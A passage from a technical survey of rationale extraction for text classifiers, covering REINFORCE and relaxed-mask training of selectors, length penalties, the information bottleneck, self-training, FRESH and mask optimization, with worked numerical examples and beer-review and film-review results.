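$$I(Y; R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

The training data fix $H(Y)$, so maximizing the mutual information means minimizing $H(Y \mid R)$. The predictor's average cross-entropy can't fall below $H(Y \mid R)$, and it reaches that value if the predictor's probabilities match the true label frequencies for each rationale. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, prove results of this kind for predictors with enough capacity. Training the predictor thus estimates how informative the current rationales are, and training the selector makes them more informative. Squared error works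 similarly, since its minimum is the variance in the ratings that the rationale leaves unexplained.

This restatement also shows that the objective gives less reward for evidence that overlaps with what is already selected. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, so that $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A phrase that indicates the right label 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits. A second phrase, just as reliable and with independent errors, adds only 0.21 bits to the first. With a high enough length penalty, the selector will leave out the second phrase, so a rationale can include "tedious" and omit "dull" even when the two are equally good evidence.

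In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) consider this a basic weakness of the maximum mutual information (MMI) objective. In passages that people had marked as describing a beer's aroma, they replaced some of the words with random words from elsewhere in the review. A trained predictor's loss fell quickly as the share of original words rose to about 60%, and more slowly after that. A selector that has found most of a passage therefore gets little guidance towards the rest.

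Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a selector can score well by using meaningless words as a code for the label, which is called degenerate selection.

### Learning from sampled masks

A 145-word review has $2^{145}$ possible masks, or about $4 \times 10^{43}$, so nobody can compute the expected cost exactly. Ordinary backpropagation doesn't help train the selector either. Backpropagation works by calculating how a small change in each probability would alter the cost, but the predictor receives only a 0 or 1 drawn at random using that probability.

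Lei and colleagues get around this by differentiating the expectation instead of the draw. For one review, the expected cost is a sum over all masks, and once a mask is fixed, its cost doesn't depend on $\theta$. Only the probabilities do:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c(z)] = \sum_z c(z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta = p_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Substituting this turns the sum back into an expectation:

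$$\sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, c(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

The training program can draw a few masks, compute the quantity in brackets for each one, and average the results. This average is an unbiased estimate of the selector's gradient, and the estimator is known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE. The predictor is easier to train because its gradient is the expected value of $\nabla_\phi\, c(z)$, which backpropagation can compute for each sampled extract.

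The formula for a single word shows where the difficulty lies. In the independent version, word $t$ has a selection logit $a_t$, a number that the selector converts into the probability $p_t = 1/(1 + e^{-a_t})$. The derivative of $\log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ with respect to $a_t$ is $z_t - p_t$, so one sampled mask gives the estimate

$$g_t = c(z)\,(z_t - p_t)$$

The estimate for every word in the review uses the same $c(z)$. If the predictor did well, the cost doesn't show which of the kept words helped. The selector therefore has its own credit-assignment problem over the choices in the mask. Friedberg's program, which Minsky described, credited each instruction whenever the whole program succeeded, and in any one sample this estimator similarly credits all the choices alike. The selector can still learn because the errors cancel over many samples.

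### Three words and one cost

For example, a text might have only three tokens, "great", "pour" and ".", each kept with probability 0.5. The cost $c(z)$ is 0.1 if the mask keeps "great" and 0.9 if it doesn't, regardless of the other two. The table shows the gradient estimates for "great" and "pour" in each case. The full stop behaves just like "pour". The last two columns use $c(z) - 0.5$ in place of $c(z)$.

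| "great" | "pour" | Cost | Estimate for "great" | Estimate for "pour" | "great", minus baseline | "pour", minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| kept | dropped | 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| dropped | kept | 0.9 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| dropped | dropped | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

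Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so the average of −0.2 makes the selector more likely to keep "great". The averages for "pour" and "." are zero, as they should be, but each sample changes all three logits. If the first mask drawn drops "great" and keeps "pour", the estimate of +0.45 makes the selector less likely to keep "pour", although "pour" had no effect on the cost.

Without the subtraction, even "great" gets the wrong signal half the time. When the mask keeps "great" and the predictor does well, the estimate is +0.05, which makes the selector slightly less likely to keep the word, because the loss is positive even for a good mask. The selector learns to keep "great" only because the update when the mask drops it pushes the other way and is nine times as strong.

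The number subtracted from the cost, 0.5 in this example, is called a baseline. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all masks add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

With a baseline of 0.5, the signal for "great" is exactly −0.2 in every sample. Training now makes the choices in a better-than-average mask more likely and those in a worse-than-average mask less likely.

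This perfect result depends on the probability being 0.5. If the selector keeps "great" with probability 0.8, the average cost is 0.26. With that as the baseline, the estimate is −0.03 when the mask keeps the word and −0.51 when it doesn't. Both have the right sign, but they differ a lot in size.

The baseline also doesn't remove the noise for the other words. "Pour" and "." still get a random push of 0.2 in either direction, as large as the real signal for "great". In a 145-word review with 144 such words, all at probability 0.5, we would need to average over about 144 masks to bring the combined noise down to the size of the signal. Real selectors drop most words with high probability, which reduces the noise, but the example shows why training on a few sampled masks can be slow and unstable. Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction as a possible improvement.

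### The beer-review results

Lei and colleagues tested on 994 reviews in which people had marked which aspect each sentence describes. They trained a separate system for each aspect on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, chosen so that the aspect's rating was less correlated with the ratings for the other aspects. The table shows the percentage of selected words in sentences about the right aspect. All methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

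| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector, independent choices | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector, recurrent choices | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The selector's advantage over attention is large for appearance and palate and smaller for smell. The linear model extracted the words and two-word phrases with the highest weights. It probably did badly because a word such as "great" has the same high weight whether the sentence is about the beer's colour or its smell. Its scores are still better than chance. Judging from later results on these annotations, about 18% of the words in a typical test review are in sentences about appearance, 15% in sentences about smell and 12% in sentences about palate, so randomly chosen words would score about those percentages.

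The measure counts every selected word in the right sentence as correct, including "the" and the full stop. A score of 96.3% therefore means that the selector found the right part of the review, not that 96.3% of the words it selected were good evidence for the rating. The scores also don't show how much of the relevant text the selector missed.

The learning curves are consistent with noisy credit assignment. In the first few rounds of training, both versions of the selector picked mostly irrelevant words. Precision then rose quickly, sooner for the recurrent version, but both versions ended with similar precision.

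Lei and colleagues also tested the method on finding similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum. The body of a question is often full of irrelevant detail, while its title is a good summary. On the test set, searching with the full body gave a mean average precision (a measure of how high the right answers rank) of 53.0, and searching with the title gave 60.0. Searching with the recurrent selector's extracts worked slightly better than searching with the full body, scoring 54.6 when the selector kept 12% of the words and 55.6 when it kept 33%. Some extracts contained error messages, which rarely appear in titles but are useful for finding people with the same problem.

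### Masks that gradients can pass through

The sampled gradient uses only one number from the predictor, its error. Because the predictor is a neural network, backpropagation could compute how that error depends on each word separately if the mask could take values between 0 and 1. Several later methods use such masks.

The most common is Gumbel-softmax. For a word with selection logit $a_t$, it computes

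$$\tilde z_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_t + g - g'}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are random numbers from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The result is above ½ with probability $p_t$, so it behaves like a blurred version of the original draw. The random numbers don't depend on the selector's parameters. Once the program has drawn them, $\tilde z_t$ changes smoothly with $a_t$, and the predictor receives each word's vector multiplied by $\tilde z_t$.

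In the three-token example, suppose the loss falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.1 as the mask value of "great" rises from 0 to 1, and the other two tokens don't affect it. The slope is then −0.8 for "great" and zero for "pour" and ".". Each sample makes the selector more likely to choose "great" and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, so the credit-assignment problem among the choices disappears. A real predictor's slopes are less simple and describe only the effect of small changes, but each token still gets its own signal.

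The relaxed mask provides a gradient, but the predictor trains on words that are partly present. A low temperature makes the mask values nearly binary but also makes the gradient vanish for most draws. If $a_t = 0$ and $g - g' = 1$, a temperature of 1 gives a mask value of 0.73 and a slope of 0.20, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.99995 and 0.0005. A high temperature gives a useful gradient, but that gradient is computed on partly present words, and the finished system must either keep or drop each word.

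In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) chose Gumbel-softmax because they found REINFORCE "quite unstable". Their printed formula uses one random number and has $\log p_t$ in place of the logit. If implemented as printed, it would give a word with probability 0.5 a mask value above ½ only 39% of the time.

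### Exact zeros and a target length

A Gumbel-softmax value is never exactly 0, so no word is completely hidden from the predictor during training. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones as well as values in between. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The selector computes these for each word. A random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then becomes a mask value in three steps:

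$$k = \big(1 - (1 - u)^{1/\beta}\big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad s = l + (r - l)\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, s))$$

The first step draws a value from the Kumaraswamy distribution. The second stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, for example to $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$. The third, called rectification, sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With these bounds and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the mask value is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws, exactly 1 in about 21%, and in between in about 64%. Training can change the shape parameters to make exact zeros or ones more likely.

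The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula:

$$P(h = 0) = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{-l}{r - l}\right)^{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}$$

The expected number of kept words is the sum of $1 - P(h = 0)$ over the words in the text, so the length penalty no longer requires sampling. If the choices for different words are independent, the expected number of breaks also has a formula.

Bastings and colleagues use these formulas to let the developer set a target for how much text to keep, such as 13% of the words. During training, the program raises the penalty while the selector keeps too much and lowers it when the selector keeps too little. In the 2016 system, the developer sets $\lambda_1$ and learns how much text the model keeps only after training. When Bastings and colleagues tried adjusting the penalty this way with binary masks and REINFORCE, training became unstable, and the selector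 sometimes kept every word.

On the beer reviews, with the same percentages of words kept, the new distribution scored 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 system and got 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%, close to the original figures. The clear improvement is on palate, since the other two scores had little room to rise.

They tested classification on single sentences from film reviews, with five labels from very negative to very positive. When the systems kept about 40% of the words, accuracy was 45.8% with the new distribution and 42.2% with the binary masks, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that read everything. The paper describes the new distribution as reaching full-text performance, which was true on the validation data but not quite on the test data.

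A disadvantage is that a word can stay partly masked even after training. If a word's mask value is most likely to fall between 0 and 1, the system uses the expected value of the distribution. A reader who sees that word highlighted can't tell whether the predictor received it at full strength or one-fifth strength. During training, a word whose mask value is exactly 0 or 1 also gets no gradient from the prediction error in that sample, because the rectified function is flat there.

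### The information bottleneck

Paranjape and colleagues control length differently. They start from the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory for compressing data. Applied to rationales, it favours extracts that contain as little information as possible about the text $X$ and as much as possible about the label $Y$:

$$\min\; I(X; R) - \beta\, I(R; Y)$$

Neither quantity is easy to compute for a neural network, so they derive an objective that the system can minimize instead:

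$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q_\phi(y \mid z, x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p_j \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = p \log \frac{p}{\pi} + (1 - p) \log \frac{1 - p}{1 - \pi}$$

The first term is the predictor's cross-entropy. In the second term, $p_j$ is the probability of keeping unit $j$, and $\pi$ is the proportion of the text that the developer wants to keep. A unit is a whole sentence in most of the experiments. The constant $\beta$ now sets the weight of the length term.

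With $\pi = 0.1$, the penalty is zero for a sentence that the selector keeps with probability 0.1, 1.76 for a probability of 0.9, and 0.07 for a probability of 0.01. This discourages the selector from keeping a sentence unless doing so improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, but unlike the 2016 penalty, it doesn't push the probabilities all the way to zero.

The connection to the principle is looser than the name suggests. The second term penalizes masks that depend on the text, whereas the theory concerns how much information the extract contains about the text. Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask that keeps everything doesn't depend on the text, even though the extract is then the entire text. They rule this out by setting $\pi$ below 0.5. In practice, the method works as a length penalty with an adjustable target.

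It comes close to that target. On MultiRC, with a target of 25% of the sentences, it kept 26%, while a model trained with a version of the 2016 penalty that no longer applies once the extract is short enough kept 11%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the target was 20%, and the two methods kept 22% and 4% respectively.

The bottleneck also improved predictions, though not to the level of a full-text model. All the systems compared used BERT. On film reviews, the F1 score for classification was 84.0 with the bottleneck, 81.8 with the adapted penalty and 91.0 with the full text. On beer reviews, the mean squared errors were 0.016, 0.018 and 0.015 respectively, and the F1 score for overlap with human annotations was 53.1 with the bottleneck and 49.3 with the adapted penalty. Part of the gap on film reviews may come from masking sentences, since the bottleneck reached 93.5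 with masks over words and a somewhat different network.

Paranjape and colleagues also replaced the length term with human rationales for a quarter of the training texts. This raised the score almost to the full-text model's on FEVER (88.8 against 89.5) and MultiRC (66.4 against 66.8). On film reviews it raised the score only from 84.0 to 85.4.

The finished system keeps the same percentage of sentences in every text. This makes methods easy to compare, but the system keeps as many sentences from a review with one decisive sentence as from an equally long review full of complaints.

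### A classifier that reads everything

In all these systems, the predictor works without most of the text. This is supposed to guarantee that the dropped words can't affect the prediction, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2024) keeps the full text for the prediction and trains rationale extraction alongside it.

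A single transformer does both jobs. It reads the text $x$ and produces a label and, for each possible label, a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1. The mask is used to make two altered copies of the text:

$$x^{+} = m\,x + (1 - m)\,b, \qquad x^{-} = (1 - m)\,x + m\,b$$

Here $b$ is the vector of a filler token with no content. In $x^{+}$, words with low mask values fade towards the filler, and in $x^{-}$, words with high mask values do. The program feeds both copies back into the same transformer $M$. Apart from terms that favour short and continuous rationales, the loss for a text with label $y$ is

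$$-\log M(x)_y \;-\; \log M(x^{+})_y \;+\; \max\big(0,\, M(x^{-})_y - \alpha\big)$$

The first term trains the classifier on the full text as usual. The second rewards masks that keep enough evidence for the label. The third penalizes masks that leave evidence in $x^{-}$, until the probability of the label on $x^{-}$ falls to a small value $\alpha$. This penalty encourages the selector to include both "tedious" and "dull", which mutual information alone barely does. The second and third terms affect the transformer's parameters only through the mask, so the transformer never learns to classify the altered copies.

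To get phrases instead of isolated words, Brinner and Zarrieß let each word influence the mask values of its neighbours. The transformer computes a weight $w_i$ and a width $s_i$ for each word, and the mask value of word $j$ is

$$m_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-d(i,j)^2 / s_i}\Big)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the two words. A word with a high weight and a large width brings its neighbours into the rationale. In their experience, the usual penalty on breaks worked badly, since strengthening it soon led the selector to keep either everything or nothing.

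They tested the method on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews and on 954 abstracts from invasion biology, labelled with the hypotheses they address. The table compares the method with their version of the 2016 system. Overlap measures agreement with human rationales as an F1 score.

| | Classification F1 | Overlap | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
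| Film reviews, 2016 system | 0.930 | 0.508 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Film reviews, self-training | 0.975 | 0.544 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| Biology abstracts, 2016 system | 0.753 | 0.270 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Biology abstracts, self-training | 0.777 | 0.416 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

An ordinary classifier scored 0.965 on the film reviews and 0.776 on the abstracts, so the method adds rationales without losing accuracy. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the slight difference in scores to variation between training runs. The larger gain in overlap on the abstracts probably has to do with the separate mask for each label, since one abstract can address several hypotheses.

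The comprehensiveness scores are impressive, but the third term of the loss optimizes for comprehensiveness almost directly. The method also depends on how the classifier responds to partially masked texts, which it was not trained on.

Because the classifier reads the full text, words outside the rationale can influence its prediction. The rationale is therefore a claim about what the classifier relied on, and it needs the same kind of testing as a rationale extracted from an already trained classifier. Training also takes longer, because the transformer must process the altered copies and the masks take more rounds to learn than the labels.

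### Beer reviews in 2025

Researchers still use the beer reviews to compare selectors, now usually with two labels, positive and negative. *Breaking Free from MMI* keeps the 2016 architecture but trains the selector to choose words that make the predictor's internal vector long, rather than words that reduce the prediction error. It uses vector length because networks tend to produce long vectors for features they have learned and short ones for unfamiliar input. In the experiment with partly replaced passages, the vector's length rose even faster as the last genuine words were restored.

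*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original objective and adds a third network that looks for meaningless words the predictor has learned to rely on. In the paper's best system, the selector and predictor also share part of one network.

The table shows results from both papers. The scores for the vector-length method and the methods compared with it come from *Breaking Free from MMI*. A GRU is a recurrent network that starts without BERT's extensive pretraining. Precision is the percentage of selected words that people had marked.

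| System | Words kept | Appearance, precision | Appearance, F1 | Aroma, precision | Aroma, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 2016 objective | 15% | 75.0 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| GRU, vector length | 15% | 81.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 68.7 |
| GRU, 2016 objective (adversarial paper) | 20% | 69.8 | 72.1 | 43.6 | 49.8 |
| GRU, shared network and third network | 20% | 80.0 | 82.7 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| BERT, 2016 objective | 10% | 40.0 | 25.2 | 49.1 | 32.0 |
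| BERT, vector length | 10–11% | 79.7 | 49.9 | 74.3 | 57.6 |

The precision of 75.0 for the 2016 objective is well below the original 96.3, but the later studies use different networks, labels and training methods, so their figures are comparable only with each other. The lower figure isn't evidence that the original result was wrong, since Bastings and colleagues came close to 96.3 when they repeated the experiment.

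The vector-length objective's gain is fairly convincing for appearance, where F1 rose by 6.2 points and varied by about 2 points between training runs. For aroma, F1 rose by 2.9 points, but the 2016 objective's scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 points over five runs. The more reliable benefit for aroma may be stability, as the new objective's scores varied by only 1.1 points. Combining the two objectives worked better than using either alone, with F1 scores of 75.2 and 71.3.

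*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* used one random seed for all its experiments on text. The 2016 objective's scores on aroma vary so much that its low score of 49.8 could be largely bad luck. In the same paper, it scored 63.7 when it kept only 10% of the words.

A network that predicts the label better can select worse evidence for it. With the 2016 objective, replacing the GRU with BERT raised the accuracy of the appearance predictions from 78.2% to 91.5%, but the precision of the rationales fell from 75.0 to 40.0. The F1 score also fell, partly because the extracts were too short to cover all the marked words, but that doesn't explain the loss of precision. Both papers take their BERT figures for the 2016 objective from the same earlier study, yet they print different numbers. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives a precision of 48.7 and an F1 of 20.0 for appearance, and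 that precision is still well below 75.0.

Both papers also report that their methods match and sometimes beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. That model was already small by 2025 standards, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well larger models would extract the same passages.

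## Extracting rationales from a trained model

Joint training produces a new classifier with its own rationales, but many developers want rationales for the predictions of a classifier they already use. They can score every word and keep the highest-scoring ones, or search for a mask that preserves the prediction. They can also use the existing classifier to shorten the training texts, then train a second classifier on the extracts. If the classifier is a large language model, they can ask it which words it used.

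### Scoring the words

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) groups word-scoring methods into families. A deletion score is the change in the classifier's output when the word is removed. A gradient score is the gradient of the output with respect to the word's vector, often multiplied by that vector. An attention score is the word's share of attention. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text and uses the linear model's weights as scores. A word's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to many different sets of the other words.

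A small invented classifier shows how these scores can disagree. In the review "It's just incredibly dull", each word has a value for how strongly it points to a negative label: 0 for "It's", 1 for "just", 1 for "incredibly" and 8 for "dull". The classifier's score is the attention-weighted average of these values. If a word is missing, the classifier rescales the remaining attention weights proportionally so that they sum to 1. The score for the whole review is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.0.

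| Word | Attention | Gradient times value | Fall in score when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| just | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.22 |
| incredibly | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.00 |
| dull | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.14 |

For a one-word rationale, attention selects "incredibly", while gradients and deletion select "dull". Deleting "incredibly" makes the review look more negative, because most of its attention moves to "dull". For a two-word rationale, attention and gradients both select "incredibly dull". Deletion selects "just" and "dull", because "just" has the second-highest deletion score, −0.22, and a fixed length of two requires a second word even if its score is negative. If the rationale has to be a continuous span, the best two-word span by deletion is also "incredibly dull", with a total score of 0.14.

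That total poorly predicts the effect of deleting both words. Deleting both lowers the score by 2.5, from 3.0 to 0.5, more than deleting any other pair does. Single-word scores don't measure effects like this one, which appear only when the experimenter removes the whole candidate rationale.

The scores also differ in how much computation they take. Attention takes one pass through the network, a simple gradient takes one pass forwards and one back, and deletion takes a pass for each word. Shapley values take many more. A common kind of approximation uses random orders of the words, and with 25 orders, a 500-word text takes about 12,500 passes.

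### Choosing the score and length for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose the scoring method, length and type of rationale separately for each text. They score the words in six ways, including attention, gradients and LIME. For each scoring method, they form candidate rationales of every length up to a limit, both as separate top-scoring words and as continuous spans. They keep the candidate that changes the classifier's output most when masked.

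With a limit of two words, this procedure picks "incredibly dull" for the invented classifier. The sentence is an example from Chrysostomou and Aletras, whose real classifier gave the same result. Attention with a fixed length of 20% marked only "incredibly", while the flexible method, with a limit of 40%, marked "incredibly dull". They call the longer rationale more informative for the task. That is a judgement about plausibility, and the larger change in the output is better evidence for faithfulness.

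They tested the method on film-review excerpts, news topics, reports of clinical trials and MultiRC. Their two measures are rescaled versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) also uses. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.50 on a blank text, 0.70 without the rationale and 0.80 on the rationale alone. Blanking the text lowers confidence by 0.40. Removing the rationale lowers it by 0.20, half as much, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. Keeping only the rationale lowers it by 0.10, a quarter as much, so sufficiency is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. On this scale, higher is better for both.

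| | Film excerpts | News topics | Clinical trials | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, best single score, fixed length | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Comprehensiveness, everything chosen per text | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Sufficiency, best single score, fixed length | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Sufficiency, everything chosen per text | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

The fixed-length rows use separate top-scoring words. The gains in comprehensiveness are partly built in, because the method picks the rationale whose removal changes the output most, and comprehensiveness is higher when removal causes a larger change. Sufficiency is a more independent test, and its results are mixed. For clinical trials, a continuous span of fixed length reached a sufficiency of 0.85, compared with 0.49 for the flexible method. The flexible rationales were usually shorter, which tends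 to lower sufficiency.

However, the fixed rows show the best score for each dataset, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. When Chrysostomou and Aletras let only the score vary from text to text, sufficiency was significantly better in 18 of 24 comparisons than with a single score. The method therefore protects against a bad choice of score more than it improves on the best one.

One clinical example shows a limit of both measures. The classifier wrongly predicted that one treatment had significantly better results at 12 months. The fixed-length rationale included the part of the sentence reporting no difference at 12 months, while the flexible-length rationale stopped before it. Both rationales got perfect scores, but only the flexible-length one gives a reader a clear idea of what misled the classifier.

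Trying every length is slow on long texts, so Chrysostomou and Aletras increase the length in steps of 2% of the text. This made the search about seven times faster with similar results. A limit of 20% still leaves ten lengths to try. With six scores and two types of rationale, that makes 120 candidates to test, in addition to computing the scores.

### Optimizing a mask

The candidates in that search all come from existing scores. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for the mask directly. They reuse the mask from their self-training method, with its weight $w_i$ and width $s_i$ for each word, and the two altered copies of the text, $x^{+}$ with the rationale kept and $x^{-}$ with it faded out. But the classifier $M$ is now fully trained and doesn't change. For each text of $n$ words, the program adjusts only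 the weights and widths to minimize

$$-\log M(x^{+})_c + \log M(x^{-})_c + \alpha_m \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i\Big)^2 - \frac{\alpha_s}{n} \sum_i \log s_i$$

where $c$ is the label to explain and $m_i$ is the mask value of word $i$. The first term rewards a rationale that is enough for the label, and the second rewards removing the evidence from the rest of the text. The third penalizes long rationales, and the fourth favours large widths and therefore connected phrases.

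On the film reviews, $\alpha_m$ was 1. The length penalty is squared, so extending a rationale from 10% to 20% of the text adds 0.03 to the penalty, while extending it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The first extension improves the objective if it raises the label's probability on $x^{+}$ from 0.80 to 0.83, even if the second term doesn't improve. Gains from the second term can be much larger, because each tenfold reduction in the label's probability on $x^{-}$ improves the objective by 2.3, while the penalty for keeping the whole text is only 1. The objective therefore strongly rewards including repeated evidence.

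An optimizer can also exploit a classifier's odd responses to inputs unlike its training texts. Brinner and Zarrieß point to image classifiers that make confident predictions on what looks like random noise. To make such exploitation less likely, they use the smooth masks, add random noise to both copies, and set 5% of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random in each step.

They tested the method on a BERT classifier, using 200 film reviews for which DeYoung and colleagues had collected comprehensive human highlights. In the table, word overlap is an F1 score for individual words. Phrase overlap is an F1 score for whole highlighted phrases, with ERASER's matching threshold of 0.5. Lower sufficiency scores are again better.

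| Method | Word overlap | Phrase overlap | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized mask | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Deletion, five word pieces at a time | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley values | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| Optimized mask without the second term | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
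| Optimized mask without the fourth term | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |

Integrated gradients add up the gradients at a series of inputs between an empty text and the real one. The version in the table sums the scores within each word's vector.

The optimized mask agreed best with the human highlights, but Shapley values did clearly better on both tests of faithfulness. Brinner and Zarrieß note that Shapley values are computed by adding words one at a time and recording the change in output, which is close to what the tests measure. This explains the result, but it doesn't mean the optimized mask is more faithful.

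The last two rows give results with one part of the method removed. Without the second term, comprehensiveness falls from 0.518 to 0.304. Without the preference for wide phrases, comprehensiveness rises slightly but phrase overlap drops by almost half, so this preference mostly improves plausibility. Brinner and Zarrieß also chose their settings by how coherent the rationales looked, which probably improved agreement with people too.

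Extracting a rationale takes hundreds of passes and gradient computations, or two to three minutes per text with the standard BERT. At two and a half minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take over 17 days on one machine. The self-training method avoids this repeated computation by training the network to produce a mask directly, but it requires training a new classifier.

### Training a second classifier on the extracts

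Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, also train a new classifier, but they avoid the unstable joint training of selector and predictor. They call their pipeline FRESH. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to score every word, for example by attention or gradients.
2. Cut each text down to its highest-scoring words or its best continuous span. A separate selector can learn to make these cuts, but in the simplest version a fixed rule is enough.
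3. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on the extracts and the original labels. It never receives a full text, in training or in use.

Because each model trains separately, the selector needs no gradient through a yes-or-no choice. The table shows classification F1 scores for rationales made of separate top-scoring words. All systems use BERT or a closely related model.

| | Film excerpts (20% kept) | News topics (20%) | Clinical trials (10%) | Film reviews (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
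|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Joint training, 2016 design | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| FRESH, attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| FRESH, gradients | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

FRESH with attention scores well above joint training on three of the five datasets and about the same on the other two. It is also much more stable. On the film excerpts, its scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 over five training runs, while joint training's ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The comparison may slightly understate how well joint training performs. The jointly trained selectors tended to keep all or none of the text, so Jain and colleagues cut their rationales to the target length at test time, and the predictors may not have trained on extracts of that length.

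A high score on extracts is less impressive if almost any extract would score well. The film reviews average 728 words, so a 30% extract has about 220. Jain and colleagues showed crowd workers extracts from 100 reviews. The workers identified the correct label for 92% of FRESH's continuous spans, but also for 84% of randomly chosen ones. On MultiRC, the figures were 69% and 65%, compared with 87% for human highlights.

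The rationale explains the predictor, not the classifier that supplied the scores. Suppose the first classifier relies on "Carrey", but its attention is highest on "tedious". The pipeline extracts "tedious", and the predictor learns to use that word. "Tedious" then correctly shows what the predictor received, but not why the first classifier labelled the review as negative. The scores therefore don't have to be faithful, but a developer also can't use FRESH to explain decisions that the first classifier has already made. She has to deploy the new predictor to benefit from the guarantee.

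The guarantee covers only which words reached the predictor. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline doesn't readily show why the selector chose those words or how the predictor used them. The selector still reads the full text, as it does in joint training.

### Asking a language model for its own highlights

A large language model can classify a text and then list words as the rationale for its answer. This is convenient, but the list is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it reflects the computation that produced the label. An experimenter has to test whether it does.

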